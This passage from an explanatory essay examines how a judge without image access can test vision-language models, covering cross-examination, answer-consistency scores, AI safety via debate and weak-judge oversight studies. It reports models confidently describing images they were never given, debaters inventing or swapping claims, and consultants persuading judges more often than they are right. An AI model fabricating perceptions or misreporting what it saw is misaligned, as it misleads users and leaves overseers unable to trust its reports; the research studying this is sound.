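The 100 questions are spread over three kinds of claim and two answers, so each percentage must be based on few cases. Although the two columns look similar, the judge learns far more when the model contradicts its caption than when it confirms it. On the AMBER benchmark, about 8% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentions in captions are not in the image. If the same held for the images in the manual check, an object in a caption would have a 92% chance of being in the image before anyone asked about it. A yes would raise that chance to 97%,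 and a no would cut it to 6%.

The wording of a yes/no question may also push the model towards yes. mPLUG-Owl's scores on the hardest version of POPE imply that it said yes to about 296 of the 300 questions, although half the objects were absent. A judge learns almost nothing when such a model says yes, but a no is more credible because the model rarely says it.

Han and colleagues then used the contradictions to train a model. They had it write three captions for each image and trained it to prefer the captions that received fewer noes. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of AMBER captions with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. (They give the untrained model's rate as 29.4% in another comparison.) The captions covered about 50% of the real objects, compared with 51% before training, so the drop did not come simply from describing less. This is good evidence that the noes pointed to real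 errors. The gain was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger model, whose rate fell from 26.6% to 25.2%.

The method did not fix errors in reading text, which matters for a licence plate. When shown a photograph of a parking meter that charged $4 an hour, the original LLaVA-1.5 gave the price as $4.20 and the trained version gave $7.23. If two sessions disagree about a plate, the model may therefore have misread it rather than made it up, as with near misses in repeated sampling.

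### One option at a time

*Drawing on Liars Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (2012) describes work in which human liars also became less consistent when they had to give one report as a drawing and the other in speech. The nearest equivalent for a text-only judge is to change the form of the answer. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compares the option a model chooses from a list with its yes/no answers about each option separately. A consistent model should say yes to the option it chose and no to all the others.

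Their score uses three probabilities for each option k:

- M(k) is the probability that the model chooses k from the list.
- Y(k) is the probability that it says yes when the question is about k alone.
- R(k) is the lowest probability with which it rejects any one of the other options.

The consistency score for the question is the largest value, over all the options, of

√( M(k) × √( Y(k) × R(k) ) )

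Suppose the options for the colour of the parked car are navy, black, red and white. The model chooses navy from the list with probability 0.9 and says yes with probability 0.95 when asked about navy alone. If it rejects black with probability 0.9, and red and white with higher probabilities, the score is 0.91. If it instead says yes to black with probability 0.6, R falls to 0.4 and the score to 0.74. Like the statement and negation pairs in UHP detection, this check catches a model that agrees with whatever it is asked. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does require the model's probabilities, which a judge with only text would have to estimate by asking each question many times.

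Gu and colleagues tested eleven open models. InternVL-3.0 chose the right option for 93% of one set of questions about everyday photographs, but when it answered yes or no to each option separately, it singled out the right one for only 54%. Its average consistency score was 0.56. The inconsistency arose partly because models often accepted more than one option. A model may therefore reach high accuracy on multiple-choice questions with a good deal of guessing or elimination.

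The score can also help a judge decide which answers to keep. Gu and colleagues selected the answers for which the choice from the list and the combined yes/no result both had a probability above 0.5. In most cases where a model's average score on a benchmark was above 0.3, more than 80% of the selected answers were right. But they acknowledge that a biased model may be consistent and wrong, so a model that says the sky is blue out of habit can pass this check too.

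### Questions that plant their answers

A follow-up question can also give the model information. "What colour is the cyclist's jacket?" implies that there is a cyclist wearing a jacket. If the model invented the cyclist in its first account, the judge has now passed the invention on to another session that might never have produced it.

How much harm this does depends on how readily models follow text that contradicts an image. Studies from 2025 had already found that vision-language models may prefer common knowledge to an image that contradicts it. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired each of 499 pictures of strange scenes with a question whose obvious answer was wrong and a false sentence that supported that answer. GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions correctly from the picture alone and 7.9% when the false sentence was added, even though the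 prompt told it to give priority to what it saw. It adopted the false claim in 92% of cases.

Lai and Huang then split the task between two calls to the same model. The first call, the witness, receives the picture and the question and writes an account. The second, the arbiter, receives the question, the witness's account and the false sentence, but not the picture, so it is a blind judge. It is instructed to favour the witness if the witness is confident. In one of the two versions, the witness also sees the false sentence.

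| Model | Single call with false sentence | Two calls, witness sees the sentence | Two calls, witness does not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns differ only in whether the witness had read the false sentence, so comparing them is the fairest test of keeping the witness uninformed. Five of the six models did better when the witness had not read it, by 3.5 to 20.5 percentage points, while Kimi-K2.5 did about 5 points worse. For most models, splitting the work into two calls helped more, but Qwen3-Instruct did best with everything in a single call.

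The size of the effect also depends on which model writes the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences behind these figures. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 got 68% right in a single call. Vaguer versions of the original sentences raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on the strange pictures to between 39% and 48%, possibly because they pointed it to the right subject. Lai and Huang changed several features of the sentences at once, so they cannot say which one made the detailed versions harmful.

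Lai and Huang built these cases to mislead, and they put the false text in a statement next to the question, not in a detail within it. Their figures therefore do not show how often an ordinary follow-up question misleads a model, and they did not test audio or video. Still, the results give the judge a reason to keep the earlier account out of each new session and to mention as little of it as possible. But a question that mentions too little may be ambiguous, and two truthful answers about "the car" may seem to contradict each other. "The parked car nearest the camera" identifies one car without suggesting its colour or plate.

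### Cross-examining the street photograph

Suppose the model's first account describes a navy car with the plate KVD 4817 parked outside a bakery under a blue sky, and a cyclist in a red jacket riding past. The judge opens a new session for each question, attaches the same file and quotes nothing from the account. The answers here are invented.

| Question | Answer | Could a model answer without the photograph? |
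|---|---|---|
| How many wheels does a car in this picture have? | Four | Yes |
| What is the road surface made of? | Asphalt | Usually |
| On which side of the road is the parked car nearest the camera? | The right | Only by guessing between two sides |
| Is the front or the back of that car visible? | The back | Only by guessing between two ends |
| What language is on the shop sign? | Japanese | Only by guessing |
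| What red things are in the picture? | A postbox and an awning | Only by guessing |

The answers about wheels and asphalt fit the account but add almost nothing to its credibility, because their guess rates are so high. The other four are more useful. If the camera was pointed along the street, a car on the right seen from behind faces the way traffic moves in a country that drives on the right, but Japan drives on the left. Unless the car is parked against the traffic, at least one of the three answers is wrong. The red jacket is also missing from the list of red things. That could be an oversight, so the judge might ask in another session for everyone in the picture and what they are wearing, without mentioning a cyclist.

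How many clashes should the judge tolerate? Say that on a question that only the image settles, the answer fits a grounded account 95% of the time and an invented one 70% of the time. An invented account then gets through ten such questions without a clash less than 3% of the time. But a grounded account gets through all ten only 60% of the time, so the judge should not reject an account at the first contradiction. The likelihood ratio works out as follows, if each answer fits or clashes independently of the rest:

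| Clashes in ten questions | Likelihood ratio | Chance of grounding from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 4% |

With these figures, one clash in ten still leaves the account more likely grounded than not, and two clashes reverse that.

The 70% figure may be too low, because it assumes that a model without the photograph makes up a somewhat different street in each session. If the model always makes up the same street, with a car on the right seen from behind and the same sign over the same shop, its answers may also fit together 95% of the time. The ratio for ten matching answers is then 1, and further questions about the same scene will not help.

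## The case for opposed witnesses: debate before a judge who cannot see

In cross-examination, the judge has to guess which claims to question, because the account of the street photograph may contain thirty claims, of which only the one about the cyclist is false. The case for debate is that a second model, given the same photograph and rewarded for beating the first in an argument, can look for the cyclist and has an incentive to report that there isn't one.

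In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their version, two models take turns making short statements, and whatever one gains, the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether that is true in a particular setting. If the claim holds, debates can be short, because each model attacks the weakest point in its opponent's case and the judge has to settle only the point on which the dispute ends.

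### Pixels that cannot be false

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a small image classifier to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, and used it as the judge. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

In the debate, one player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both see the whole image and name their digits at the start. They then take turns revealing one pixel each, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits it rates as more likely. The players are search programs that try thousands of continuations against the judge before each move, so both play close to their best. The honest player won an image only if it beat all nine possible false digits. It did so on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

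When the liar did not have to commit to one digit, so that any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's win rate fell sharply, to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A judge who stages a debate should therefore get both answers in writing before either model sees the other's output.

The players could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if such evidence cannot be a lie, and compare the alternative to arguing about a coin toss that nobody reveals. Even true evidence can be inadequate if the rules restrict what a player may show. Most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke, which kept an honest player from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

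Irving and colleagues also describe an informal game with human players, in which the judge must decide whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The debaters talk freely, but each may reveal only one pixel during the game. Suppose the honest player says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player can answer that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument narrows until they disagree about the colour of a single point, which the honest player reveals to win. Debaters rarely have to reveal a pixel, because a false statement about its colour loses as soon as the opponent does so. Irving and colleagues report that players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie, but leave formal experiments to later work.

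### Four vision-language models and a text-only judge

Adhikari and Lapata kept the hidden image and removed the pixels. Their debaters were four open vision-language models of about seven billion parameters each: two versions of Molmo (Molmo-O and Molmo-D), LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from MathVista, from MME, which asks yes/no questions about perception and simple reasoning, and from MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images. For each pair of models the procedure was as follows:

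1. Both models answer the question. If they agree, the question drops out.
2. Each model writes a description of the image.
3. Each argues for its own answer over two rounds. In the second round it can reply to what its opponent wrote in the first.
4. The judge receives the question, both answers, both descriptions and the transcript, and chooses an answer. On multiple-choice questions it may choose an option that neither model defended.

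In the consultancies, each model defended its own answer to the same questions, also over two rounds. The table gives accuracy on the questions where models disagreed, averaged over each model's opponents and the three datasets.

| | Molmo-O | Molmo-D | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.7% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 55.0% |
| Judge after consultancy | 46.5% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 59.9% |
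| Judge after debate | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

The 59.3% for Molmo-O is the judge's accuracy in debates where Molmo-O argued one side, usually against a better model, so it does not mean that Molmo-O's own perception improved.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how well the judge chose, because the debaters defended different answers and at most one could be right. The four models alone average about 42%, so one of the two debaters must have been right in about 84% of debates. A judge who picked between them at random would score about 42%, and one who always picked the right debater would score about 84%. The actual judge scored about 59%, so it sided with the right debater in about 70% of the debates that had one, or less if some of its correct verdicts were options that neither debater had defended. That is clearly better than chance, but a verdict this accurate has a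 likelihood ratio of only about 2.3.

The 59% also leaves out every question on which the two models agreed, including those they both got wrong. If both models answered every MME question with a yes or a no, the published scores imply that Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision gave the same wrong answer on about 190 of the 2,374 questions, and none of those errors reached the judge.

### What the opponent adds

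Consultancy, which has no opponent, produces much of the improvement seen in debate. On Molmo-O's questions, debate adds 28.6 points and consultancy alone adds 15.8. For Qwen2.5-VL, debate adds 5.5 points and consultancy alone adds 4.9. A judge who questions only the best of the four models does almost as well as one who hears that model debate.

Debate does protect the judge against picking a bad witness. The judge's accuracy after consultancy ranges from 46.5% to 59.9% depending on the consultant, while after debate it stays between 58.6% and 60.5%. This helps because a blind judge often doesn't know which model sees best. If the judge does know, debate can make results worse. Adhikari and Lapata report that this happened with very unequal pairs, such as Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME. The same calculation from the published scores suggests that Qwen2.5-VL was right on about 73% of the MME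 questions where those two disagreed, so it would have been hard for debate to do better than simply believing Qwen2.5-VL.

The two procedures also differ in how closely a model's success at persuading the judge follows its accuracy. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than it was right. Adhikari and Lapata call such models "deceptive", but the label refers only to these two rates, not to intent. In debate, a model's win rate was roughly in line with its accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision was an exception, winning less often where it was more accurate.

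Part of this contrast follows from the rules. Two consultants who give different answers to the same question can both persuade the judge, because each appears alone. Only one of two debaters can win, so their win rates can average at most 50%, only 8 points above an average accuracy of 42%. But the rules don't make the more accurate debater win more often, so the fact that it usually did is better evidence for debate than the contrast is.

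Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found a similar weakness in consultancy over nine sets of questions, most text only. When the consultant chose its own answer, the judge did well if the answer was right and badly if it was wrong. When the same model had to defend its choice against an opponent, the judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Overall accuracy did not always rise. Which error is worse depends on the judge's purpose. A blind person checking a medicine label, for example, would probably accept some needless doubt to get fewer false assurances.

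In one of the nine sets, a two-option version of MMMU, the judge could see the image, so this set did not test blind judging. The judge was also the same model as the debaters, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it was no weaker than they were. Debate did not differ significantly from letting the judge answer alone (p = 0.11), and consultancy was significantly worse than both. But in that comparison Kenton and colleagues had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which they admit makes consultancy easy to beat. When consultants and debaters chose their own side, the judge was about as accurate with consultancy as with debate. Adhikari and Lapata's consultants always defended their own answers, so their comparison is fairer to consultancy.

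Neither study trained its models to win. The debaters were only instructed to argue, whereas the players in the digit game searched for the pixel that would most damage the opponent. The argument that a rival has a motive to expose falsehoods is therefore largely untested here, and training could make debaters better at exposing errors or better at hiding them.

### Weighing perception or working out the answer

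Because the judge is more than four times the size of the debaters and is good at reasoning, it may reach correct verdicts without assessing how accurately either debater perceived the image. In one of Adhikari and Lapata's sample judgments, the question is whether an image contains fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater reports two grey cars and one minivan but argues for "yes", apparently mistaking two for less than one. The other counts one of each and argues for "no". Both counts make the correct answer "no", so the judge could reach it by arithmetic without knowing which debater had counted correctly.

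Some questions don't require the image. Adhikari and Lapata give the example of an MMMU question about how many molecules of saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. A text-only model that has learned the formula of saccharin, C₇H₅NO₃S, can work out that the oxygen atoms limit the total to four molecules, which is the correct answer.

Adhikari and Lapata don't report a control run in which the judge receives only the question and the possible answers, so we don't know how much of the 59% the judge would have reached by itself. It could be a large share. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.1% on MathVista from the text alone. In *The Cost of Language* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 79 multiple-choice questions about images with 93.7% accuracy when it had the image and 48.1% when it didn't. Those questions were a selected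 group, and the settings differed between the two runs, so the figures give only a rough indication of what guessing and general knowledge can achieve.

If the judge mainly contributes reasoning, debate should help more on MMMU and MathVista than on MME, where more of the questions are simply about what is in the picture. Adhikari and Lapata plot the results for each dataset without printing the numbers. They single out MMMU, where all four models did badly alone, as a dataset on which the judge added significant value, and their example of a debate doing harm comes from MME. This fits the suspicion that the judge mainly contributes reasoning but doesn't prove it, because MME also has only two possible answers and larger gaps between some of the models.

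The consultancy results support the same conclusion. A judge that hears only Molmo-O raises accuracy from 30.7% to 46.5%, with no second witness to correct Molmo-O's errors. Some of that gain must come from noticing that the model's argument does not support its answer, and some may come from the judge's own expectations. The source of the gain does not matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but a judge that reasons its way to an answer has learned little about whether a particular description is grounded. Reasoning would help it very little with the plate or the cyclist.

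### What the judge's instructions reward

The instructions in Adhikari and Lapata's preprint tell the judge to list each debater's premises and score them from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility. The judge keeps only the premises with the top score on all three, then checks whether they fit the same debater's description of the image.

A premise earns marks for acceptability if it makes sense "based on common sense". In a dispute about a photograph, this rule favours whatever the judge would have guessed, though it is sensible for most arguments. If one model reports a green sky and the other a blue one, common sense supports the blue sky even when the photograph shows a green one. Irving and colleagues had raised a related worry that people may keep believing a false statement whatever the opposing debater says.

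Under these scoring rules, a premise earns marks for credibility by giving as much detail as possible. A model that invents a cyclist can also invent the bag on the handlebars, while an opponent that has looked and found no cyclist has much less to describe. A model that reports a plate as too blurred to read also has little to describe. Irving and colleagues recommend that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, but these rules include no such reward.

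Checking premises against the debater's own description is more useful. In the minivan case, the debater that claimed to see two grey cars had described an image of clouds and sky, and the judge held this against it. But a fabricated description can match a fabricated argument, particularly when the same model writes both.

Debaters on opposing sides may not even stick to their own observations. In a sample debate about a shaded map of hospital beds in the United States, Debater A first wrote that Georgia was darker than New Jersey, and Debater B wrote that New Jersey was darker. In the second round, each made the other's original claim while still defending its own answer, so each debater made at least one false claim. A judge can notice these contradictions and discount both debaters, but cannot tell from the exchange which state is darker.

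Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model that hallucinates descriptions can lead the judge to a false conclusion. They did not measure how often this happened. That would require debates in which only one side has the image, and their experiments include none.

### Quotations the judge can trust

Most of the encouraging results on debate with hidden evidence come from experiments with text. Usually, two debaters have read a story or an article and the judge has not. The debaters may quote from it, and in Kenton and colleagues' version a program checks whether each quoted passage appears in the article. As with the pixels in the digit game, a dishonest debater can choose misleading quotations but cannot make them up.

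Under these conditions, three of the four judges that Kenton and colleagues tested were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy or when answering alone, without the article. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than when it answered alone. All four judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves.

Verified evidence is not enough by itself, though. In earlier experiments with human debaters and judges, debate did not improve accuracy on the same kind of reading questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did find a benefit, again with human debaters. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 researchers attributed the difference to their setup: debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story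 at all, whereas judges in the earlier work had some time to read it. Kenton and colleagues report that the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Adhikari and Lapata point out that their judge had no equivalent of a checked quotation, because it received only the debaters' descriptions. This is the main reason to be cautious about applying results from text to images. A quotation lets the judge see a small part of the hidden input, but a description such as "the last character of the plate has a bar across the top" is another perceptual claim. The judge can check whether the claim fits the speaker's other claims and whether the opponent disputes it. If the opponent does, the judge cannot check either debater's statement against the image.

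### A critic whose objections the judge cannot check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer some evidence on what happens when a judge does not test the claims it hears. They used programming problems and the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and hid nothing from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its solution unopposed.

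They scored the judges by macro-F1, which weighs performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge worked through the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written. One of those two judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed from consultancies, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debates.

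Both conditions failed in the same two of only five pairs, so these results cannot show which condition matters more, but they are still relevant to a blind judge. A judge can check a critic's counterexample by running the program on it, but a blind judge cannot look for the cyclist in the photograph. On a purely perceptual question, it has only testimony. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs treated the critic's objections as testimony too, even when they could have checked them. A vision-language model does easily meet the other condition, since it knows more about the photograph than a judge who cannot see it.

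The study also suggests that the procedure could be shorter, since nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant change when they cut debates from three turns to one. These results seem to conflict with the cat-and-dog game, where the liar loses because the dispute narrows turn by turn to a single point. Perhaps models that have not trained at debate do not narrow a dispute this way, or perhaps narrowing matters only when the debate can end by revealing a pixel.

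Elasky and colleagues tested whether the gain on the programming problems came simply from hearing a second model. They gave the judge two independent consultants, and the judge still did worse than with debate. Adhikari and Lapata did not run this comparison for images. It would be useful because two separate descriptions are easier to collect than a debate and already show where the models differ.

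Most other recent work on debate between vision-language models has a different purpose. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) has some models propose solutions while others check and weight them, and reports accuracy 2% to 7% above earlier methods of this kind. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compares the accuracy and efficiency of collaborative and adversarial debate on text and image questions. Both papers test whether a group of models answers better than its members do, not whether a judge without the image can tell who is right. *Debate with Images* (Fang, Hou and colleagues) is closer to the judge's problem because it uses debate to catch models that understand an image correctly and then misreport it. A rival's knowledge should be especially valuable there, because the same model might repeat the misreport if asked again.

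### Training on the judge's verdicts

If the judge's verdicts are right often enough, researchers can use them to improve the models. In *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, the published version of the study, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) turned each verdict into a worked answer and trained four vision-language models to produce such answers. They always tested the models on a dataset left out of training. The table gives accuracy over the three datasets combined.

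| Model | Before training | Trained on consultancy verdicts | Trained on debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

Debate verdicts improved all four models, including two that had never taken part in a debate. Only one score fell (Qwen2-VL on MathVista, from 56.7% to 53.0%). The improvement on unfamiliar datasets is good evidence that the verdicts contain something useful. But for three of the models, the debate verdicts were only 0.6 to 2 points better than the consultancy verdicts, so most of their gain did not depend on an opponent. Learning to reason step by step before answering may explain part of that gain.

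The same text-only model that judged the debates also wrote the worked answers, under instructions to write as if it could see the image and to leave out any mention of the debaters. One answer explains that a blue umbrella in a boat is directly below a black one and partly hidden by it. The models are therefore trained on answers that read as observations but were written by a model that never saw the image. It is unknown whether this makes the trained models more inclined to fabricate perceptions, since Adhikari and Lapata measured only whether the final answers were correct.

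### Debating the street photograph

Suppose one model reads the plate as KVD 4817 and another reads it as KVD 4811. The first describes the last character as having a bar across the top, and the second describes it as a plain upright stroke. Each description fits that model's answer, and nothing else in the photograph depends on which is true. The judge therefore has no way to tell which model is right, and more rounds of debate would only produce more statements of the same kind.

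The judge has more to check in the cyclist example. The rival might say that the supposed red jacket is a postbox by the kerb. The first model then has to say where the postbox is, what the cyclist hides from view and which way the bicycle points, and its answers may contradict what it has already written. The rival picks out the doubtful claim and offers another explanation for it, which a cross-examining judge cannot do.

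A judge who holds the file might also use something like the revealed pixel. Each model could name one small region of the photograph, and an ordinary program could print that region's colour values as numbers for the judge to read. The models can choose a misleading region but cannot alter the values. A dark bar across the top of the last character would show up in a few rows of numbers and support the 7. Adhikari and Lapata suggest partial visual access for the judge as future work, though not this scheme. It remains to be tested how many regions a text-only judge would need for harder questions, such as whether there is a cyclist.

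Without such evidence, a debate can end in a confident verdict even when neither model has anything to see. If the upload failed for both, each could still invent a plate and defend it for two rounds, and a judge told to favour detail could declare a winner.

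## The case against agreement: models that describe images they were never given

There is a good case that a model can describe an image it was never given without contradicting itself or failing to defend its description. The checks in the last three sections all assume that it will eventually do one or the other.

A judge can usually infer a lot about an image from the question asked about it, and so can a model. Anyone who asks whether there is evidence of pneumonia has probably attached a chest X-ray, and a model trained on many radiology reports can write a typical one. The report will be consistent because the model generates each sentence to fit the ones before it. If the judge asks again in a new session, the question and the training are the same, so the model may well report the same findings. It can also use what it learned about typical X-rays to answer follow-up questions. Agreement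 shows that the model is very likely to give a particular answer, but the reason may be either the image or the question. As Asadi and colleagues point out, a mirage can be coherent throughout, in which case searching for contradictions won't expose it.

Training does little to discourage models from describing images they were never given. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that the usual training objective never covers blank or unrelated images, so the model answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. The ten base models in that study answered this way for 45% to 88% of such images before further training taught them to decline. Asadi and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that models also learn to ignore images during ordinary training whenever they can reach the right answer more easily from prior knowledge.

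### Questions with nothing attached

To measure how often models describe absent images, Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from brain scans to satellite views. A typical question was what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They sent the questions with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 then classified each response as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time.

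Asadi and colleagues found that the mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt told them to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data". This is a common kind of instruction, and a judge might use it to try to make a model more careful.

The measure is fairly crude. An invented description with one hedge in it does not count as a mirage, so the rates may understate how often models invent descriptions. But a response that answers a question from general knowledge without describing anything could count as one. Asadi and colleagues added "Answer based on the image" to questions that could be read as general ones, such as one about the phase of the moon, and that sentence may have encouraged models to invent.

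Other evidence suggests that models often notice when an image is missing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an analysis of about 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions, in which the models declined about 82% of the time because no image was attached. At most about 18% of the responses could therefore have been mirages, far below the Phantom-0 average. The wording of the request may account for some of the gap. Asadi and colleagues found that the same models noticed a missing image more often in their consumer apps than through the programming interfaces developers use, but that adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed this advantage. A failed upload that leaves a line like that in the message would therefore be especially risky. The Phantom-0 rates are also for models that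 were current in late 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The invented descriptions are detailed and mostly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a non-existent floor plan as that of a church and listed its labels, including the chancel, nave, vestry and font. A judge who then asked what else was on the plan would probably hear about more parts of a church, because the word "church" is enough to suggest them. Gemini 3 Pro said that a non-existent newspaper was in Spanish and cited two mastheads, "El Financiero" and "El País". A careful judge could question that answer, because a newspaper normally has only one name.

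### Right answers without images

Mirages are harder to catch because they often lead to correct answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from four image benchmarks and two video benchmarks, without the images or videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

Some of that is luck. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. If a model scores 75% on them with the images, guessing at random would keep two-thirds of that accuracy. Comparing accuracy without images to random choice is fairer. Asadi and colleagues give the number of questions each model got right, so this comparison is possible for three of the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy without images, then with them.

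| Benchmark | Random choice | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8%, 61.5% | 44.9%, 63.5% | 32.1%, 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9%, 65.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 37.9%, 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9%, 76.0% | 49.6%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

Without images, the models beat random choice by 12 to 29 percentage points, so the questions alone clearly contain a good deal of information about the answers. But the counts don't fully support the paper's stronger claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy images added. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 39.9 points on MedXpertQA-MM and 36.7 on MicroVQA, more than it scored without them. Perhaps the counts and the claim come from different runs.

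Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of its answers in the style of someone reading an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues call some of these indistinguishable from the reference explanations, though they describe no test in which readers tried to tell them apart.

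This model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark, which the radiologists presumably were not. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, so its score is weak evidence of how well anyone could guess the findings of an ordinary X-ray. But it gave correct answers and plausible visual explanations without seeing the images, so a judge who cannot see the images either cannot treat such responses as proof that a model saw them.

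A judge who tests how guessable a question is by telling a model that there is no image and asking for its best guess will get too low a figure. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three of the benchmarks in the table. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 and worse in five. They think that a model which answers as if an image were present uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when told to guess. The warning may also just have made the model more cautious, in which case its guesses would still understate how guessable the questions are.

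### Two hundred diagnoses of missing images

Whether resampling would catch a mirage depends on how much the invented answers vary. Asadi and colleagues come closest to measuring that variation in an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro. They asked it to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, and told it that one image was attached, but attached nothing. They repeated the request 200 times with different random seeds for each of five kinds of image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole.

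"Normal" and no diagnosis, which includes refusals and empty responses, were both among the most common results. But diagnoses of disease were more common overall, and included melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The answers therefore varied, and a judge who asked several times might have noticed. Asadi and colleagues chart the answers but do not state each diagnosis's share in the text. The share of the most common answer alone would limit how often two answers match. If that share is *m*, two answers match at least *m*² of the time, because that is how often both are the most common answer. They match at most *m* of the time, because the second answer never has more than an *m* chance of repeating the first. If the most common diagnosis makes up 30% of the answers, two requests agree between 9% and 30% of the time, and if it makes up 90%,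 they agree between 81% and 90% of the time.

The table shows how strongly the result depends on the text prior. All the distributions are invented.

| What the model answers without an image | Two answers match | Five answers match |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis 90% of the time, another 10% | 82% | 59% |
| Four diagnoses, at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 30% | 1.3% |
| Ten diagnoses, equally often | 10% | 0.01% |

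Suppose a model that uses the image gives its usual diagnosis 95% of the time, so that five answers match about 77% of the time. Five matching answers then have a likelihood ratio of about 60 in the second row and over 7,000 in the third, but only 1.3 in the first, where the judge learns almost nothing by asking five times.

Some of the published invented answers do vary between settings or models. When asked for the language of the same non-existent newspaper, Gemini 3 Pro answered Spanish at one reasoning-length setting and Chinese at another. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. Neither question strongly favours one answer. "Is there an abnormality?" favours yes, because a mention of a mole or an ECG already suggests that somebody is worried.

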